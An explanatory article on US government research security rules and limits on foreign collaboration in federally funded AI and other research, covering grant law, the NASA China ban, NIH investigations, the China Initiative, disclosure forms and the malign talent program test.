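# Research security rules and limits on foreign collaboration in US government AI research grants

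## How a federal research grant works and what the security rules attach to

Research security rules are conditions that the United States government attaches to its funding for scientific research. They are meant to protect that research from theft, hidden foreign influence and misuse by foreign governments, especially China's. Most of the research, in AI as in other fields, is unclassified and published, so the rules deal less with secrets than with who else pays a researcher, which foreign posts they hold and whom they work with. For years, the rules mainly required researchers to disclose these ties. Since 2025, agencies have also begun to prohibit some foreign partnerships.

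### Who pays for AI research, and who signs

Five agencies account for about 92 percent of the research and development money in the president's budget request for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. They are the Department of Defense, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Department of Energy, the space agency NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Defense alone makes up 62 percent. (Since September 2025 the executive branch has also called it the Department of War.)

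AI is a small part of this. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) records a White House request of $2.8 billion for AI research and development in fiscal 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* breaks down the previous year's planned core AI spending by agency: $494 million at NSF, $314 million at the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, $309 million at NIH, $233 million elsewhere in Defense and $187 million at Energy. The Defense Department's total, including DARPA, is the largest at $547 million, but the ranking depends on what is counted, since NIH planned a further $808 million for AI within other kinds of computing research. These figures are requests and plans, and Congress often appropriates different amounts. NSF matters more to university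 computer scientists than its total suggests, since the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* lists computer science among the fields in which universities rely on it most.

An agency makes an award to an organization, not to a scientist. The terms for these arrangements come from part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the government-wide grant regulation usually called the Uniform Guidance. eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2026), in its March 2026 text, defines the recipient as the organization that gets money directly from an agency. The recipient does the work largely on its own under a grant, while the agency takes a substantial part in it under a cooperative agreement. A recipient can hand part of the project to another organization, the subrecipient, through a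 subaward, and the regulation then also calls the recipient a pass-through entity.

Suppose a university wins an NSF grant to study how AI models fail under attack. It gives a nonprofit a subaward to build the tests and rents computing time from a cloud company. The nonprofit carries out part of the research, so it is a subrecipient. The cloud company sells the same service to anyone, so it is a contractor, and the sale does not make it subject to the grant program's rules. Under eCFR's *2 CFR Part 200 Subpart D* (2026), NSF has no direct legal relationship with either of them. NSF deals with the university and monitors how well it oversees the nonprofit.

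The terms of the award still apply to the subaward unless they provide otherwise. eCFR's *§ 200.332 Requirements for pass-through entities* (2026) requires the university to check that the government has not barred the nonprofit from federal money, tell it every requirement that applies, judge the risk of fraud or noncompliance, read its reports and make sure it corrects problems. An agency has no agreement with a foreign subrecipient, so it can control that organization only by working through the recipient or by stopping the recipient from making the subaward.

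The Uniform Guidance defines an organization as foreign based on its location, regardless of the citizenship of the project's staff. A laboratory in Toronto run by Americans is a foreign organization, and a California nonprofit staffed entirely by foreign nationals is not.

Both the scientists and their employer sign certifications, as the Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies* (updated November 2026) describes. The senior/key personnel, the people a proposal names as leading or substantially shaping the research, each file two standard forms. The first is a biographical sketch, on which they also certify that they are not party to a malign foreign talent recruitment program. Such a program is tied to a country such as China or to a listed institution, and offers a researcher benefits in return for acts such as transferring research or hiding the tie. The second form,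 "current and pending (other) support", lists all the money, positions and in-kind help behind their research, foreign and domestic. The employer certifies that each of these employees knows the talent-program rules and complies with them.

### Where a rule gets its force

Rules about foreign ties are set at several levels of the federal government, and news reports often fail to distinguish them. Statutes, such as the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, are at the top. Presidential memoranda come next. The most important here is National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) of January 2021, which directed agencies to standardize disclosure and tighten security. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, writes the Uniform Guidance, and individual agencies issue notices to the institutions they fund. The terms and conditions of each award are the lowest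 level.

Many provisions in the statutes and the memorandum are instructions to agencies, and they affect scientists only after an agency acts. Under eCFR's *§ 200.105 Effect on other issuances* (2026), an agency can bind recipients only through public notice and comment or, where a statute or regulation permits it, by writing the requirement into the terms of an award. A White House guidance document or an agency head's announcement does not bind recipients by itself. Anyone who wants to know which requirements bind a particular project has to read its award.

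A requirement can take years to pass from one level to the next. Congress required research security training in the 2022 act. The Association of American Universities' *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026) lists the dates the agencies set for making it mandatory: 1 May 2025 at the Department of Energy, 2 December 2025 at NSF, and 5 August 2026 at NASA. For more than a year, then, two professors in the same department could be under different rules because different agencies funded them.

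Agencies also may not add requirements to those in the Uniform Guidance unless a statute, regulation or executive order specifically requires it or one of a few listed exceptions applies, according to eCFR's *§ 200.100 Purpose* (2026). If the Uniform Guidance conflicts with a statute, the statute prevails, under the clause reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 200.101 Applicability* (2026). The Uniform Guidance ordinarily prevails over an agency's handbook. A change to the Uniform Guidance therefore reaches every agency's grants at once. OMB proposed such a change on 29 May 2026 in its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). Congress has frozen it until 11 December 2026 through a continuing resolution, a stopgap spending law. The block still depended on that resolution in late November, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of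 Physics.

### Open research and export control

These security rules coexist with an older policy that favors openness. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary work and industrial development. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government is to use classification, and the agency is supposed to decide on it before making the award. If the research is not classified, the government may not restrict its "conduct or reporting" except as statutes provide.

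The directive responded to concern about Soviet acquisition of American technology. It cites a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little of it. The directive's principle has held up for forty years. The Department of Defense restated it to its research offices in a memorandum, which the Association of American Universities published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) reports that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed the changes since 1985, including China's rise, and in 2024 still judged the principle valid.

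NSDD-189 is legally weaker than its reputation suggests. It is a presidential directive, so a later president can replace it, and its exception for statutes lets Congress impose any restrictions it likes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early critique, found a loophole for renewed control in the directive and its cover memorandum. The words "conduct or reporting" matter for the newest rules. A duty to disclose restricts neither, but a ban on working with a given university restricts the conduct of research, and is hard to reconcile with the directive when an agency imposes it without a basis in statute.

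Export control is a separate body of law that restricts the transfer of specified goods, software and technical information to foreign destinations. It applies to everyone, with or without a federal grant. Under its "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Fundamental research is largely exempt. In 2001 COGR, an association of research universities, read NSDD-189 as putting university research of this kind outside export controls, with no limits on who may take part. But the exemption is easy to lose. Under Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a project that accepts limits on publication or on access by foreign nationals no longer counts as fundamental research.

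Research security rules apply even to research that this exemption covers. According to the Congressional Research Service, export controls and classification restrict information, while the research security framework focuses on risky relationships and behavior among the people doing the work. For example, a published paper on how to detect deception in a language model raises no export problem. But if one of its federally funded authors omitted a paid post at a Chinese university from the disclosure form, that would be a research security violation, even though every result in the paper is public.

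### The restricted-party lists

Agencies increasingly use existing government lists to decide which foreign institutions are risky. Of the three that come up most often, the Department of Defense maintains two, both named after sections of annual defense authorization acts and covered in AAU's chronology.

| List | Keeper | What lands an organization on it | What listing originally restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
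| Entity List | Department of Commerce | Activities that the US government judges contrary to its national security or foreign policy | Exports: a supplier needs a license to send the organization goods, software or technology under US export rules |
| Section 1260H list | Department of Defense | Being a Chinese military company that operates, directly or indirectly, in the United States | Nothing by itself; a law for fiscal 2024 then barred the Department from contracting with listed companies |
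| Section 1286 list | Department of Defense | For academic institutions in China, Russia and elsewhere: malicious practices, or operating under the direction of a military or intelligence service. It also names foreign talent programs | Nothing by itself; the Department published it in 2023 along with its policy for security reviews of fundamental research |

These lists were all created for purposes other than barring research partners. The Entity List exists to stop shipments, and the Section 1286 list, which includes many Chinese universities, started as a warning to reviewers. Congress and the Department of Defense have since attached research funding bans to the two Defense lists, so an entry can now have consequences that nobody considered when adding it.

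### Three forms of rule

A research security rule takes one of three forms, whatever its legal source, and the form determines how much of a researcher's life the rule affects.

A disclosure duty requires someone to report a tie. The usual example is the form for current and pending support. Universities with NSF money must also report each year any financial support of $50,000 or more from a source associated with a foreign country of concern. The CHIPS and Science Act defines these countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any other country that the secretary of state designates. A disclosure duty does not make the tie unlawful or determine what the agency does with the information.

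A spending limit restricts what award money may pay for, but the recipient may still do the same activity with other funding. Examples include a ban on foreign subawards and the provision in the fiscal 2021 defense act that bars "foreign entities of concern" from receiving federal microelectronics incentives.

A conduct limit restricts what a funded person or institution may do, regardless of whose money pays for it. A researcher who belongs to a malign talent program cannot work on a federal project, even if the program uses no federal money. The law also restricts Defense Department and NSF funding for universities that host a Confucius Institute, a language and culture center backed by the Chinese government, no matter who pays for the center.

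A professor with a federal AI grant might write a separate paper with a colleague in Beijing, using a private foundation's money. A disclosure duty would require the professor to report the foundation's support. A spending limit would not apply to the paper, because the grant pays for none of it. Under a conduct limit, the professor could lose the grant for writing the paper. In practice, spending and conduct are harder to separate because grants pay salaries. If the grant covers the professor's summer salary, it arguably pays for an afternoon in July spent on the Beijing paper, and a badly drafted spending limit can then work much like a conduct limit.

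These rules also affect AI safety organizations, the nonprofits and academic groups whose main work is reducing harm from advanced AI. Federal AI money funds research close to theirs. The National Science and Technology Council lists AI security and resilience, benchmarks and evaluation frameworks among the subjects the AI budget supports. A group may win an award itself, or it may do the testing on a university's grant and take on the university's terms through a subaward. A small group is exempt from running a formal research security program, which is required only of institutions with more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. But its lead researchers sign the same certifications as those at a large university, often with no compliance office to ask. Groups that recruit abroad, or that work with Chinese researchers on risks common to both countries, have more ties to report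 than most laboratories of their size. Limits on conduct matter most to these groups because those limits also cover privately funded projects.

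## 2011 to 2022: the NASA ban on work with China and the China Initiative

The first of these bans to single out a country dates from April 2011. Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that writes NASA's budget, added a clause to that year's spending law to stop NASA from working with China. The clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, expires with the funding it governs, so Congress has had to keep renewing it, most recently in January 2026, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*.

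### What the Wolf Amendment bars

The original ban barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on any "bilateral policy, program, order, or contract" with China or a Chinese-owned company, or on official Chinese visits to NASA sites, according to the full text printed in Federal Times' *NASA's budget prohibits work with, visitors from China* (2011). NASA promptly suspended its only active agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which covered geodynamics, and its working groups with the Chinese space agency.

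The text of the ban does not mention research grants, but NASA extended the ban to them through a notice effective 25 April 2011, quoted in UC Merced's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA)*. The notice covers recipients and subrecipients, and it applies even when no money passes between the partners. NASA also counts any company incorporated under Chinese law as Chinese-owned. Colorado State University's *NASA Certification Chinese Affiliations* (2025) explains that this includes Chinese universities and research institutes, and that the American university must certify compliance for each proposal or award.

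The scope of the ban depends almost entirely on the word "bilateral", which the 2011 clause does not define. NASA explains its reading of the word in its *PRC FAQ for ROSES*, which answers applicants' questions about its space and earth science grants.

| What a NASA grantee wants to do | How NASA treats it |
|---|---|
| Publish a paper whose authors all work at US or Chinese institutions | Bilateral: no NASA money may support it |
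| Publish the same paper with a co-author from a third country | Generally multilateral, and allowed |
| Employ a Chinese citizen who has no post at a Chinese institution | Allowed |
| Employ a US citizen who also holds a post at a Chinese university | Barred |
| Use Chinese data that anyone can download | Allowed |
| Agree with a Chinese institute, even orally, to get data | Barred |
| Attend a large international conference in China | Generally allowed |

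The ban covers Hong Kong and Macau but not Taiwan, and it applies regardless of how sensitive the research is. If an astronomer in Ohio and another in Beijing write a paper on the shapes of galaxies, they may not use NASA money even for the journal's page charges. They generally may if a colleague in Toronto joins them, although the astronomer in Beijing learns just as much.

The ban restricts how NASA funds are spent, and NASA accepts that a grantee may also work with Chinese scientists on a project funded by NSF. The grantee must keep that project separate from the NASA one and spend no NASA funds on it. Nobody from a Chinese institution may take part in the NASA project.

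Under the 2011 clause, only a new act of Congress could authorize an exception. Later versions let NASA certify one itself. *Culberson Will "Vigorously Enforce" Restrictions on NASA-China Relationship*, a 2015 article on SpacePolicyOnline, quotes the terms then in force, which required NASA to send Congress a certification at least 30 days before the activity. NASA had to certify that the activity carried no risk of transferring technology or data with security or economic implications, and that nobody would knowingly deal with officials whom the United States had found directly involved in human rights violations. NASA issues the certification under the 2015 law, although some accounts attribute that role to the FBI. A 2025 bill reproduced by Congress.wiki would require NASA to consult the FBI before certifying.

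NASA used this exception in 2013 so that its administrator, Charles Bolden, could meet the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (*Ban on US-China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA*, Physics Today). It used the exception again so that its lunar orbiter could observe a Chinese lander on the far side of the Moon in 2019. Professors cannot use the exception on their own. The University of Rochester (2024) tells its researchers that NASA must approve any exception in advance, and cites access to China's lunar samples as an example.

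### Caution beyond the law

In 2013 managers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California refused to admit Chinese nationals to a conference on the planet-hunting Kepler telescope. One of them was Ji Wang, a postdoctoral researcher at Yale. NASA's ban on work with China did not apply to him because his employer was American. His supervisor, Debra Fischer, threatened to withdraw her team, and other astronomers also planned to stay away, according to Physics World's *Astronomers call off boycott of NASA conference*.

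Wolf objected too. In his letter to Bolden, *Text of October 2013 Wolf Letter to Bolden Regarding Chinese Nationals* (2013), he distinguished the law's restrictions from NASA's own policies and argued that the law did not apply to a multilateral conference. Bolden replied, in *Text of Bolden Response to Wolf Letter Re Chinese Participation*, that mid-level managers had acted without consulting headquarters after heavy scrutiny from Congress. Some of that scrutiny had come from Wolf, who earlier that year had accused a Chinese contractor at another NASA center of espionage. A prosecutor later acknowledged having no evidence that the contractor possessed secret or sensitive material, and the contractor pleaded guilty to downloading films and pornography on a government computer. NASA let the excluded scientists reapply, and the boycott ended.

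It is harder to say how common such overcaution was. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reported in *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban* that professors in China were afraid to contact their own students at American universities. Physics Today quoted Gregory Kulacki, an analyst at the group, on people who avoided permitted projects because they could not tell what the ban covered. Both accounts come from this group, a critic of the law, and neither includes a count of the people affected.

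### Whether the ban protected technology

The most detailed defense of the ban is the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, published on 14 May 2026. The committee's staff searched a database and found more than 2,000 papers from the previous ten years that acknowledged NASA and had authors only in the United States and China. Some had only used public NASA data, and after reviewing the papers the staff counted "hundreds" as potential violations. NASA, by contrast, reported fewer than 50 certifications since the ban began.

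Several of the papers are about AI. Researchers at Baylor University and two Chinese universities credited a NASA award in a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning for high-frequency trading. A 2025 paper on decision-making algorithms had authors at the University of Texas at Austin and at Beihang University. Beihang has been on the Entity List since 2001 for its work on rockets and drones.

The co-authorship is evidence about compliance, but it does not show what the Chinese co-authors gained beyond the published paper. The committee argues that the paper is the smallest part of what collaborators share. They also learn which experiments failed, how to set the parameters and how to work around problems, little of which is published. This is a good reply to the view that open publication makes every restriction pointless, but the committee mostly infers the loss of this knowledge from the co-authorship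 and does not trace it paper by paper.

The committee also wants those who defend joint work to show what the Chinese side contributed that an ally could not. This is a reasonable demand for a laboratory that designs military radar, but less obviously so for a calculation of stellar tides, which is also on the committee's list.

The ban clearly ended most official cooperation between the two space programs. But if hundreds of projects went ahead despite it, the ban cannot have protected them, and critics cannot blame it for ending all joint work. China has since built its own space station and brought back samples from the far side of the Moon. It is unknown whether China would have moved faster with NASA's help. In Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council called the ban redundant because export controls already cover sensitive technology. His opponent,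 Dean Cheng, replied that China's military is closely tied to its civil space program, including the work at prominent universities.

The committee's best-documented case concerns a NASA award to Arizona State University, with Stanford as subrecipient. In February 2026 two committee chairmen, Grassley and Moolenaar, asked NASA about a paper that credited NASA funding and listed only Stanford and Chinese authors. According to the House Select Committee on China, NASA then found that Arizona State had repeatedly certified, apparently falsely, that there was no Chinese collaboration. NASA also acknowledged that a Stanford professor on the project had not disclosed an affiliation with a Chinese research center. The center is on the Entity List and belongs to China's main nuclear weapons complex.

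*Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported that NASA said it had adopted no new interpretation of the restriction and had applied it consistently since 2011. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's finding that the agency did no meaningful checking after it made awards. Kristin West of the university association COGR said that NASA had warned some grantees of possible suits under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. Co-authorships that NASA had not examined for years thus became a possible basis for fraud claims. The ban has also become a model. AIP reported that OMB cites it in the 2026 proposal to restrict foreign collaboration in all federal grants.

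### NIH's letters to universities

The Wolf Amendment covers joint work with China, much of which is visible in publications. By 2018, officials were more worried about grantees who had not disclosed a salary or laboratory in China. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials first treated these failures to disclose as a research integrity problem and only later as a security problem.

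On 20 August 2018 the NIH director, Francis Collins, wrote to more than 10,000 institutions. He warned that some researchers hid foreign support, that intellectual property was being diverted abroad and that some peer reviewers leaked confidential grant applications. NIH then began sending universities letters that asked them to investigate individual scientists. It could not dismiss the scientists itself because it did not employ them, but the universities knew that their NIH funding might depend on how they responded.

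In June 2020 Michael Lauer, who ran NIH's grants to outside institutions, reported that of 189 scientists, about 70 percent had failed to disclose a foreign grant and 54 percent had failed to disclose a place in a foreign talent program. *Pall of Suspicion* (Mervis, 2023), an article in *Science*, reported that NIH had by then raised concerns about 246 scientists in all, and that 103 of them had lost their jobs. More than a fifth of the 246 had been shut out of new NIH funding for up to four years. About 81 percent identified as Asian, and 91 percent of the collaborations under scrutiny were with China.

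Lauer's figures are the strongest evidence that NIH was pursuing a real problem, since its disclosure forms are meant to identify support such as foreign grants. But universities settled most cases in private, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 103 had concealed a second salary and how many had omitted something the forms did not clearly ask for at the time.

### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the Justice Department's China Initiative on 1 November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. Its targets included university researchers. The department never published a full list of cases, but Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) counted 77 in *The US Crackdown on Chinese Economic Espionage Is a Mess*, published in *MIT Technology Review*. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and nearly nine in ten defendants were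 of Chinese heritage. Many of the cases against academics rested on information they had left off forms.

The best-known conviction was of Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department. In 2011 he became a "strategic scientist" at Wuhan University of Technology, and he later signed a contract under China's Thousand Talents program for up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. His group at Harvard held over $15 million in grants from NIH and the Defense Department. He misled investigators from both agencies when they asked about the program. In December 2021 a jury convicted him on six counts, two for false statements and four for tax and bank-reporting offenses. Prosecutors never accused him of passing secrets to China. In 2023 the judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement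 and a $50,000 fine.

The case against Anming Hu depended on the Wolf Amendment. Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen, taught engineering at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, and worked on NASA-funded projects. He also had a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. The FBI arrested him in February 2020, and prosecutors charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of false statements. They argued that he had hidden the post and so tricked NASA into paying for work that the ban forbade.

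Hu was the first academic to stand trial under the initiative. In June 2021 an FBI agent admitted on the witness stand to wrongly telling the university that Hu was a Chinese military operative. The jury could not agree on a verdict. That September Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on every count, ruling that the government had not shown that Hu intended to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university had suspended Hu after his arrest, and he returned to his laboratory in February 2022.

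Three weeks later, on 23 February 2022, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen ended the initiative. He said he had found no sign that bias had driven the prosecutions, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had contributed to a harmful perception of bias. By then the White House and Congress had turned to standardizing the disclosure forms.

### What concealment cost

Some of the failures to disclose were serious. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, hid his ties to a Chinese university and a talent program while working on $4.1 million in NIH grants. He pleaded guilty to making false statements. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison and ordered him to repay about $3.4 million to NIH and $413,000 to the university.

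Institutions also paid, usually in civil settlements that did not determine liability. The Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan paid $5.5 million in 2019 over Chinese grants to two of its scientists. Ohio State paid about $876,000 in 2022 over a professor's undisclosed foreign support, and the University of Delaware paid about $716,000 in 2024.

The Delaware case comes closest to the harm that the Wolf Amendment's defenders have in mind. One of the lead scientists on a NASA grant worked on satellite radar images and deep learning. He had an undisclosed job at a Chinese university, a place in the Thousand Talents program and Chinese government research money. The House Select Committee on China found provincial records naming him as scientific lead on China's first low-cost radar satellite of its kind, apparently during the same years. The committee treats the overlap in subject and dates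 as grounds for asking whether the American money helped the satellite project, but does not claim to have shown that it did.

### What the investigations did to science

In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang (2024) studied the effect on research output by tracking the publications of more than 113,000 US life scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China before the NIH investigations with those whose foreign co-authors were elsewhere. After 2018, the first group's output fell relative to the second's. The drop was larger when they weighted papers by citations, and larger in fields with more NIH money and more Chinese collaboration.

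The comparison group is a good one because it controls for whatever affected all internationally connected scientists alike, but it can't control for shocks specific to China. The last two years of data fall in the pandemic, when China closed its borders more tightly than most countries and visa and trade disputes were growing. The study shows that working with China became a professional disadvantage for American researchers after 2018. NIH was a likely cause, but the study doesn't isolate how much of the effect was due to NIH. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also concluded that such policies had slowed American advances in some fields, though publication and citation counts support that only indirectly.

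*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023), also published in PNAS, reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent said they now wanted to avoid applying for them. Rock-Torcivia also cites the survey's findings that 65 percent worried about collaborating with China and 86 percent found it harder to recruit international students than five years before.

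These answers show widespread fear among the people whom the investigations mostly affected. They do not give a reliable rate for all such scientists, because those with the most to say may have been the most likely to reply. There was also no earlier survey or matching group of other scientists for comparison. Scientists who thought about leaving did not necessarily leave, so the study tracked actual moves through the affiliations on more than 200 million papers. It found a steady rise in scientists returning to China. Part of that rise came before 2018, and better pay and laboratories in China would also have contributed.

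*Building a Wall Around Science*, by Flynn and colleagues, used CVs and publication records to study a broader range of behavior. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter US doctoral programs and 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. The productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States fell by 8 to 11 percent. The paper attributes these changes to general tension between the United States and China, so the figures do not isolate the effect of actions by NIH or the Justice Department. The fall in new students may matter more to AI laboratories than the fall in productivity, because they recruit heavily from the same doctoral programs.

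## 2021 to 2024: disclosure, certification and training become law

In January 2021, while the Justice Department was prosecuting academics under the China Initiative, Congress and the White House each ordered the funding agencies to specify what researchers must disclose. The CHIPS and Science Act added certification and training requirements in August 2022. Some agencies took until 2026 to include the new requirements in their forms and award terms.

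### What Congress and the White House ordered

Section 223 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 became law on 1 January 2021 and is codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. It applies to every agency that spends more than $100 million a year on research outside its own laboratories. These agencies must require all senior/key personnel to disclose the amount, type and source of their research support, certify that the disclosure is complete and agree to update it. Employers must certify that they have told these personnel about their duties.

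Two weeks later, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which extends disclosure beyond research support to jobs, honorary titles and foreign talent programs. It requires disclosure from the officials who run grant programs and the outside scientists who review proposals, although reviewers need not list their research support. The memorandum also requires large institutions to set up formal security programs.

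The CHIPS and Science Act then dealt with talent programs and training. This table shows what each provision requires of people and organizations applying for grants.

| Provision | Resulting duty | Does it reach a small nonprofit? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 223 | Senior/key personnel disclose all research support | Yes |
| NSPM-33, disclosure | They also list outside posts, paid or unpaid | Yes |
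| NSPM-33, security programs | The institution certifies that it runs one | No, only institutions above $50 million a year |
| CHIPS Act, section 10631 | Senior/key personnel disclose any foreign talent program and stay out of malign ones | Yes |
| Section 10632 | They certify this when they apply and every year afterward; the employer certifies too | Yes |
| Section 10633 | The employer hands over foreign contracts if the agency asks | Yes |
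| Section 10634 | Senior/key personnel complete security training in the year before applying | Yes |
| Sections 10339A and 10339B | No Confucius Institute without a waiver; yearly reports of money from countries of concern | No, only universities with NSF funding |

Section 10636 of the act also imposes an early outright ban, excluding companies on the Defense Department's Section 1260H list from NSF's technology directorate and two other programs.

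### Filling in the forms

NSF published two common forms in November 2023, and in February 2024 the White House science office told the larger funding agencies to use them. A hypothetical applicant illustrates how the forms work. She is a computer scientist at an American university who studies how AI systems fail under attack. She has a private foundation grant, an unpaid adjunct title at a university in Singapore and a consulting contract with a company in London. A visiting doctoral student works in her lab on a Chinese government scholarship.

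She starts with the biographical sketch, reproduced in OMB.report's *Biographical Sketch Common Form*. It asks for her job title, employer, degrees, fellowships and appointments. Her unpaid Singapore title counts as an appointment because the form covers voluntary, visiting and honorary positions. She has to list outside positions from the past three years. Last, she lists publications, software or other work that shows she can do the project.

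The second, longer form is NSF's *Common Form for Current and Pending (Other) Support* (2023), which requires a separate entry for each active project and each pending proposal, including the one she is now submitting. For the foundation grant, she gives the source, location, dates, total amount, months she will spend on it each year, objectives and any overlap with the new proposal. Unpaid work counts too, and Michigan State University tells its researchers to enter a figure above zero for any project they put time into without drawing a salary.

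She must list her London contract on this form if it requires her to do research, if the work relates to her own research and could affect her funding, time or scientific integrity, or if the contract requires her to conceal the tie.

The visiting student counts as an in-kind contribution, which means non-cash help from an outside organization. The researcher must report such help if it is worth at least $5,000 and requires her time. A year of a student's work under her supervision would normally meet both conditions. She does not have to report free computing credits for another project, whatever their value, if they require none of her time. The form therefore covers less than NSPM-33, which counts all resources that support a researcher's work, regardless of value.

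She signs both forms, certifying that they are accurate and complete and that she is not a party to a malign talent program. Her graduate students normally file nothing, because agencies do not usually treat them as senior/key personnel.

The rules for updating the forms are less uniform. NSPM-33 calls for updates at least once a year, while section 223 lets each agency decide. The support form also leaves the timing to agencies, and the Congressional Research Service lists this as one question Congress may want to settle. If the computer scientist accepts a new post abroad two months into a three-year award, her deadline for reporting it depends on which agency funds her.

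NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025), in force since 2 December 2025, also requires organizations such as universities that apply for or receive awards to keep copies of contracts for any foreign appointment or other support that their senior/key personnel report, and to provide them on request.

### The test for a malign talent program

The statutory definition, in section 10638 of the CHIPS and Science Act, has two parts. The first concerns the bargain. A foreign country, or an organization that is based in, funded by or affiliated with one, gives the researcher something of value, such as cash, research funding, travel, an honorific title or a promise of future pay. As the U.S. Code sets out, the arrangement meets this part if the researcher gets the benefit in exchange for any one of the following:

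1. transferring, without authorization, intellectual property, data or other nonpublic information that a US organization owns or that came out of a federal award;
2. having to recruit other researchers or trainees into the program;
3. taking a job abroad or with a foreign-linked organization, or setting up a laboratory or company there, in violation of a federal award's standard terms;
4. being unable to end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances;
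5. having less capacity to carry out a federal award, or having to do work that substantially overlaps with one;
6. having to apply for and win money from the sponsoring government's funding agencies, with the foreign organization as the recipient;
7. having to leave the home institution or the US funding agency out of acknowledgments, against their rules;
8. having to hide the arrangement from the agency or the employer;
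9. having a conflict of interest or commitment that violates the award's standard terms.

Under the second part, the sponsor must be a country of concern, an organization based in one, or an academic institution or talent program on the Defense Department's Section 1286 list.

The statute joins the two parts with "and", so the natural reading is that an arrangement must meet both. The House passed a bill, HR 7686, to fix the awkward drafting. It would have removed the second part and added "of concern" after each mention of a foreign country in the first, but it did not become law.

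Suppose a university in Chengdu offers the computer scientist a five-year contract that pays her $6,000 a month to work there for two months each year. She can leave early only in an emergency, and she must recruit two junior researchers into the same program. Either of these terms is enough to meet the first part of the test, and the contract meets the second part because the sponsor is based in China. If she took the contract, she could not truthfully sign the certification. NSF would not accept her as senior/key personnel while the contract lasted, even if she disclosed it in full.

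Now suppose the same university invites her to lecture for a week on her published work. It pays for her flight and gives her $2,000. She can cancel at any time, and her employer has approved the trip. She receives something of value from an organization in China, but she does none of the nine things in return, so this contract is not malign. The agency may still consider the tie when it reviews her proposal for security risk.

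If the five-year contract had come from a university in Singapore that was on neither list, it would have met the first part of the test but not the second. The law would then treat it as an ordinary foreign talent program, which she would have to disclose, but the ban on malign programs would not apply. In *Guidelines for Federal Research Agencies Regarding Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* (2024), Arati Prabhakar, then the White House science adviser, defined ordinary programs very broadly, as almost any position or activity that a foreign organization rewards. Staff of the funding agencies, including academics on loan to them, may not join even an ordinary program.

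Section 10632 protects some common kinds of collaboration from agency bans on malign programs. Agencies may not use these policies to prohibit

- presenting or publishing scientific information that the law does not otherwise control;
- taking part in conferences, exchanges and research projects that involve open and reciprocal sharing;
- advising a foreign student or writing one a recommendation.

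Agency heads can add to the list of protected activities. Prabhakar's examples include invited lectures, international peer review, sabbaticals, Fulbright programs and the Nobel Prize. An activity loses protection if an institution or talent program on the Section 1286 list funds, organizes or manages it. The agency may then prohibit attendance at a conference, but the conference is malign only if it meets the two-part test.

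The third and ninth items refer to the terms of the federal award, so an agency can widen what the definition covers by changing those terms, without new legislation. If its standard terms barred funded researchers from holding posts at certain Chinese universities, a paid post at one of them could meet both parts of the definition and disqualify a researcher who previously only had to disclose it.

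The prohibition covers only current membership, so a scientist who left a Chinese program in 2019 can truthfully sign the certification. However, Prabhakar's guidelines let agencies impose conditions because of past participation.

The act calls for every senior/key person to repeat the certification each year. So far, NSF has applied this only to principal investigators and co-principal investigators, the scientists who lead a project. Since 7 June 2025 they have had to certify annually on awards made since 20 May 2024, according to Boston University's *New Annual Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program Certification for PIs/Co-PIs in Research.gov*. NSF plans to extend the requirement to the other senior/key personnel. On 25 January 2026, NIH began asking all senior/key personnel to certify in annual progress reports, according to *NIH MFTRP Certification* (Klein, 2026), an article on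 a grant-software company's blog.

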